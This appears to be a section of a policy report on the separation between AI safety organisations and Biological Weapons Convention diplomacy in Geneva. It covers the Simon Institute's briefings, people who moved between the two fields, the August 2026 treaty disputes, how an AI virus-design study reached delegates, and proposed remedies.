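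A newer effort connects AI safety groups with Geneva's security institutions. During the AI week of July 2026, four organisations launched a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks at the headquarters of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. One host was the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and officers and had sent its head of arms control and disarmament to the BWC meeting the previous December. Buzatu (2026), who chaired the launch, lists speakers from the African Union, South Africa's science ministry, an Indian university and Concordia AI. Concordia had endorsed the INHR recommendations seven months earlier, and IBBIS and RAND also appear at more than one of these events.

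### The Simon Institute between Geneva and San Francisco

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has the most regular contact with Geneva's missions of any AI organisation. It was founded in 2021 to help international bodies deal with global catastrophes, and narrowed its work to AI in 2023. It has an office in Geneva and registered six people for the December 2025 BWC meeting.

Much of the Simon Institute's work is teaching diplomats. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute gave a three-part series of briefings on AI governance to permanent missions in Geneva and ran courses in English and French for missions in New York. It has also shown diplomats what current AI systems can do, explained narrower subjects such as controls on computing power, and run workshops for negotiators on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Individual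 officials can ask it for private advice.

This resembles what UNIDIR's course does for newcomers to disarmament. But the institute's courses cover AI governance in general, so their more obvious students are diplomats who follow digital policy. The courses may reach disarmament staff only in small missions, where one person covers both subjects and might well be sent to UNIDIR's course too. Digital Watch gives no attendance figures.

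The institute also goes to where frontier AI safety staff work. An invitation on the events site Luma, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, advertised an evening with the institute's staff in San Francisco, probably in the first half of 2025, before they went on to Washington. Thirty-nine people attended. The subjects included the design of the UN's scientific panel, diplomatic channels between great powers and funding for such work. A disarmament diplomat is unlikely to get a week in California to explain how the UN works, so an organisation whose job is to do this is useful.

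It is less clear whether both sides would see it as neutral. The invitation stressed the institute's neutral facilitation and its wish to improve relations between Washington and Beijing, but also argued that the West needs a strategy "to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", partly through export controls. Many people in San Francisco would readily accept that argument. A Chinese diplomat who had taken one of the institute's courses might not, and developing countries in the BWC have long complained about export controls on biological equipment.

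### People who changed fields

In August 2019 International Gender Champions (2019), a network that promotes gender equality, celebrated that four women led the UN's disarmament work. Two of them later took jobs in AI. Renata Dwan, then director of UNIDIR, went on to Chatham House and the office of the UN's technology envoy, and in December 2025 she registered for the BWC meeting as one of six people from the Simon Institute. Anja Kaspersen, then a director at UNODA, later worked on the ethics of AI at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute. She is a weaker example of movement between the two groups, because AI ethics is a different field from the study of severe risks.

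Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador who is now the UN's technology envoy, is the only one of the five to have represented a state. He moved into international AI policy rather than to an organisation that tests or builds models.

Piers Millett was deputy head of the ISU until 2014 and now runs IBBIS, which had eight people at the December meeting. This was only loosely a move into AI. IBBIS works on screening DNA orders, which is one of the main defences against an attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen but would be needed even without AI. Still, his career shows that someone from the treaty's tiny staff can become a leading figure among the outside groups that now deal with AI.

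Only Clarissa Rios Rojas, a political affairs officer at the ISU, moved in the other direction. She was previously a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies AI alongside pandemics and other threats to humanity. Hers is also a partial case, because she came from the research community around AI safety and not from a team that tests models.

The direction of these moves fits how the two groups recruit. A think tank can hire a former UN director whenever it has the money. A foreign ministry that fills its diplomatic posts by examination cannot easily hire a mid-career AI researcher except as a temporary adviser. The UN advertises its posts, which may be why the only outsider joined the ISU rather than a national delegation.

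The five cases show that people can make the change, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it happens. All five people are fairly well known and have some connection with Geneva, so their moves were likely to be noticed. Other moves would be hard to find in participant lists, which record only a delegate's current employer. A young diplomat who joined Anthropic in 2024 would normally disappear from the BWC lists, just as one whose ministry moved them to a trade post would.

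To count moves between the groups properly, a researcher would take an old delegate list, such as the one for the BWC's 2018 annual meeting, and find out where each of the 533 delegates works now. Most are probably in other diplomatic posts or retired. For AI safety staff, the researcher would have to start from author lists and staff pages, which would miss people who never sign a paper.

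## What difference do the separate people and places make?

The separation seems to do little harm to the treaty talks, but it leaves most governments without the information about AI models that a few companies and institutes hold. Critics complain that treaty meetings have too few scientists, that AI safety staff lack the experience to make agreements between states, and that separate venues keep information from people who could act on it. Some argue that the separation is useful because it keeps companies out of negotiations and treaty politics out of model testing. All of these views rest mainly on the judgement of experienced people, and can be tested only roughly against recent meetings.

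### Do treaty talks stall for want of scientists?

The International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific unions and academies, has made the fullest case for more science. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) found that only 12 member states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted working papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. Five states have submitted eight such papers to the Working Group since August 2023. They attribute the low numbers partly to a lack of resources and partly to other priorities. They want a permanent advisory body so that every member gets the same advice, however much science it can fund at home.

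The count is good evidence that few governments contribute science to the treaty, but it doesn't show that talks would move faster if more did. Forman and colleagues concede that the policy-makers' deliberations "are not about science". The main disputes that CBW Events recorded at the August 2026 session, listed in the table, support this.

| Subject | What delegations disagreed about | Position at the end of the week |
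|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export licences | Whether importing countries may challenge a refusal to export | Partly agreed |
| Confidence-building measures (yearly declarations) | How to balance changes to the declarations with voluntary measures | Agreed |
| Verification | Whether new arrangements could be legally binding, and what talks on them should cover | Almost all of the list of topics agreed |
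| Cooperation fund | Whether non-members such as the EU may pay into it | Open |
| Science mechanism | When it reports and who sits on its committee | Largely agreed |
| Consensus and the annual meeting | Whether the new bodies must decide by consensus, and what the annual meeting may decide | Postponed |

A scientist could not have settled most of these disputes. Whether an importer may challenge a refused export licence is a question of sovereignty, and members have disagreed about it for decades. The small group on science produced agreed text on each of its three days, while the group on the fund did not meet on Thursday and had nothing specific to report on Friday. Guthrie thought that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft and that the objections in recent sessions had come from Iran and Russia. During the August session, the United States was also alone in its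 position on some points.

An episode from 2024 is stronger evidence because it involved the science mechanism itself. Many delegations wanted a special conference in 2025 to adopt the science and cooperation mechanisms. On the second-to-last evening of the December 2024 session, Russia blocked the plan by interpreting the Working Group's mandate in a way the plan's supporters rejected, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Thirty-nine states then set out their own interpretation in writing. Without Russia's objection, members might have had an advisory body within a year, however many scientists their delegations included.

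The August 2025 session is a test of whether technical people speed up discussions. More delegations brought someone from a scientific body than did so that December, and members had set aside two days for scientific developments. By lunchtime on the second day nobody else wanted to speak, so the chair moved on to the next subject. The only working paper on science came from Russia. Most speakers already supported the text in principle, and many delegates had left to help colleagues negotiate a plastics treaty, which may explain the short debate. Still, that week gives little evidence that a shortage of experts was holding up the discussion.

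In a December 2025 interview, published in The Tribune as *Science evolves at the speed of light, diplomats move slowly*, Meyer contrasted the pace of research with that of diplomacy. But he named the "international situation" and the polarised national positions that delegates bring into the room as the biggest gap in the control of biological weapons.

Scientific knowledge does matter at some points. In December 2025 Iran argued that new biology with a significant chemical component belongs under the CWC and not the BWC. Guthrie pointed out that if CWC members reasoned the same way, such work would fall outside both treaties. On the American proposal for AI verification, Guthrie wondered whether a shared system might learn from classified national data and leak it, and whether governments would trust a system whose results nobody can explain. Members would need AI specialists to answer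 these questions. But in August 2026 the United States was questioning the words "legally-binding" in the verification text, which is a matter for lawyers and ministers.

The best remaining argument for more scientists concerns the earlier, conceptual stage of the work. Guthrie observed in August that delegates had stopped discussing what science advice was for and turned to the legal wording. He thought it might help to remind them of the underlying ideas before the December session. That is one observer's opinion, but it fits his earlier complaint that most of the people who had studied the subject had rotated out.

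### Can AI safety staff make agreements between states?

The Oxford AI Governance Initiative argues that international work on advanced AI lacks experienced practitioners and institutional memory. In a *Time* opinion article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that AI developers and their advisers lack the classified intelligence to understand hostile states and groups, and the government machinery and foreign relations needed to create laws and partnerships.

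Nobody has tested this directly, since AI safety staff have never had to negotiate a treaty. The summit declarations and the testing network's agreements are not binding, but that could be because the people behind them were inexperienced or because governments did not want to be bound.

Experienced diplomats have not done much better on AI. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had talked about the issue for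 14 years. AI biorisk may be an easier subject, because the major military powers want autonomous weapons, whereas no government gains from a chatbot that helps a criminal grow a pathogen.

Safety staff, unlike diplomats, can examine a model before its release, see how it answers dangerous questions, and change it. Anthropic decided by itself to add protections to Claude Opus 4.8, whereas BWC members agreed in principle on a science mechanism in 2022 and still don't have one. But a company's safeguard covers only its own models, and the company can withdraw it. A rule that covers every developer has to come from governments.

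The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, brought together more than 50 experts on AI and biology. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one expert said that the research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models built in 2022. The organisers' account came out seven months after the meeting. Company staff may know what a new model can do before its release, but officials who rely on published studies, even in rich countries, usually learn about older models.

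### How a finding about AI reached the BWC

The clearest case began on 6 August 2026, when researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a study in *Science*. Ozkan (2026) reports in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* that the researchers used two models trained on genetic sequences, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of the genomes, and 16 produced working viruses, which killed *E. coli* better than natural ones did. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers warned against using the method to design ones that might.

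The international press covered the story the next day, for example in *Scientific American*'s *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, 2026). Outlook India's *What We Know About AI-Created Viruses Never Seen In Nature* reported that specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had written that AI could now compose viral genomes, but that the governance to steer this safely did not exist. On 17 August, 11 days after publication, Meyer mentioned AI-designed viruses in his opening remarks to the BWC session.

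CBW Events does not record Meyer naming the study, so the link is an inference from the timing and his description. His source is also unknown. He may have read about the study in the newspapers, or heard about it from an adviser or from the Johns Hopkins centre, one of whose experts had spoken at a BWC side event in December.

Eleven days is quick, but a preprint of the study had been online since September 2025. The Working Group met twice between the preprint and Meyer's remark, in December and February. A standing panel of scientists could have told members about the work almost a year earlier.

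The finding also seems to have had no effect on the text. Guthrie mentions no delegation that took it up during the week, and the science group worked only on the mechanism's procedures. One reason is the choice of "technology-agnostic" wording, which some delegates had asked for in August 2025 because a text that names particular technologies soon goes out of date. The choice is sensible, since many analysts credit the BWC's long life to its not listing technologies, but it leaves delegates nowhere to put a new finding until the advisory body exists.

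Work by AI safety groups took a longer route than the published biology in this case, as the appearances of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute help to show. He wrote a background paper for the June 2025 meeting of AI and biology experts in Washington, which the Federation of American Scientists published in January 2026. On 5 February 2026 he spoke at an online briefing for BWC members, which UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes. The other three speakers were Friederike Grosse-Holz from the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. The Working Group met four days later.

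There is a channel from AI safety staff to the treaty, and the briefing came nearly eight months after the Washington meeting. It is not known whether Chaudhry presented the same arguments to both audiences, or how many delegates watched the briefing. But any member state could have watched it without sending anyone to Geneva, so the separate venues were not much of a barrier in this case.

In December 2025 the right people were in the building, and Russia's procedural objections did more to keep AI out of that week's formal discussion than the distance between Geneva and San Francisco. INHR (2025) presented its AI recommendations on the Friday before the annual meeting, which the objections then cut to a single day. Delegations submitted their general debate statements in writing. About a dozen took the floor, and according to CBW Events none explicitly supported Russia. Meyer offered to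 use the rooms and interpreters, which members had already paid for, for further consultations. Belgium replied that its experts had gone home, and Russia refused to let them follow online.

Hersman and Nelson worry about other kinds of information. Companies hold data on users who behave suspiciously, governments hold classified intelligence, and "a dangerous silence results from these silos". A BWC delegate could do little with either. Police, intelligence services and regulators in national capitals are the ones who can act on a suspicious account.

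Hersman and Nelson's own example shows that a finding can reach such people without passing through a treaty. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a government building beside the White House. He told officials that the tubes contained the ingredients for a deadly pandemic and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. This anecdote about an expert is little evidence about novices, who gained no clear benefit from AI in Hong and colleagues' later trial. Still, Casagrande got an alarming claim to powerful officials in one visit, and few BWC members other than the United States could expect a visit like that.

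Many governments would also have no office to act on the warning. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which Forman and colleagues cite, found that 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of biological research that someone might misuse. The figure is five years old and does not cover AI, but it suggests that better information alone would change little in many countries.

Because they work separately, AI staff may also miss things that treaty specialists know. Hersman and Nelson complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglect chemical weapons and explosives, which take different technical steps. RAND, however, has tested models on chemistry as well as biology. Hersman and Nelson also think some companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data, but give no evidence for this. The OPCW's inspectors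 in The Hague know which steps in making a chemical weapon are difficult, and an AI company could learn a lot from them about writing better tests.

### The case for keeping some distance

No leading organisation in either field seems to argue publicly for keeping the two groups apart. The closest support comes from people who want to protect scientific advice. In August 2026, for example, some delegates worried about experts' conflicts of interest, and speakers at UNIDIR's dialogue agreed that the science mechanism should remain strictly advisory. A year earlier, most comments on the mechanism favoured having science lead it, not politics.

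The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines show why they worry. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins helped write these principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The United States wanted BWC members to endorse them at the 2022 review conference. In December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of the guidelines, and China said "acknowledge" was the weakest wording it could accept. American policy had changed, and members were now bargaining over the guidelines. If BWC members had to agree on the results of a test of an American or Chinese AI model, they would probably bargain over those too.

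The other half of the argument, that distance keeps companies out of negotiations, is weaker. Anthropic's head of global affairs registered for the December 2025 meeting through a non-governmental group, and AI executives had lunch with the G7 leaders. Only member states can make BWC decisions, so companies wouldn't control them even if more of their staff came to Geneva. The exception would be an AI company's employee on the science panel. Distance from diplomats also doesn't make a company's tests of its own models independent.

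### Remedies and what people have tried

Scientific advisers in delegations have the longest record. They can help a delegation understand a proposal, but judging by August 2025, their presence alone does not seem to produce a discussion. The International Science Council tried advising the negotiators directly, through an expert group it set up in August 2024. The group held two online discussions with the "Friends of the Chair", the diplomats whom the Working Group's chair had asked to lead on particular subjects, and then commented on their draft for the science mechanism. This cost little, but there is no way to tell how much it improved the draft, and Russia stopped the special conference a few months later. Forman and colleagues warn that international advisory bodies often have little access to decisions in national capitals, so their influence depends on delegates taking the advice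 home.

The trial scientific body that met in Trieste in 2024 is the nearest thing to a joint exercise, and it produced a technical report on AI by August of that year (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). Speakers covered subjects from South Africa's use of image recognition to monitor pests to the control of AI models in biology, and one called the EU and US rules of the time unspecific. Scientists from several countries produced advice on AI within months, while governments have spent over three years negotiating the rules for a body that could give such advice. The exercise could not test whether governments that distrust each other would accept advice that embarrassed one of them.

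There seems to be no published example of staff moving temporarily between an AI company or safety institute and a disarmament mission. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It reports that almost nobody works between government and industry, though the national laboratories had helped to connect the two. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which staff with security clearance can see both intelligence and company data, which they admit would take more innovation than anyone has attempted. Such teams would serve one government and its allies, so a diplomat who spent six months at Britain's AI Security Institute would be more useful to the BWC, provided the ministry then sent them to Geneva.

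The Livermore participants also thought the BWC had proved unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members. They wanted to supplement it with several arrangements for different parts of the problem, starting with a trade association for biotechnology companies. The association would give governments someone in industry to talk to, and it would not need consensus among 189 states. But it would represent its members' commercial interests, and the workshop was American and mainly concerned with American policy.

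Briefings such as the one in February 2026 are the cheapest remedy and reach the most states, but speakers can share only what is safe for everyone to hear. Experts who met in Washington in June 2025 suggested publishing general results and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. A single government could do this by vetting its own officials. BWC members would first have to agree on whom to trust, and they have not yet agreed on how to choose experts for an advisory panel.

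Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco direct the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, an attempt at more permanent support. It offers neutral help to governments that lead AI talks, including ways to preserve knowledge when officials or hosts change. It also connects officials with technical experts and studies what workable agreements on AI would require. This suits the AI summits, whose hosts change. The BWC needs it less, because the ISU and Guthrie's archive already keep the record and the main obstacle is disagreement between states.

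The Lab is too new to have results. One early test will be whether the 2028 host inherits usable contacts and papers from Switzerland's 2027 summit. Another will be whether the Lab's private round tables include the officials who cover the BWC.
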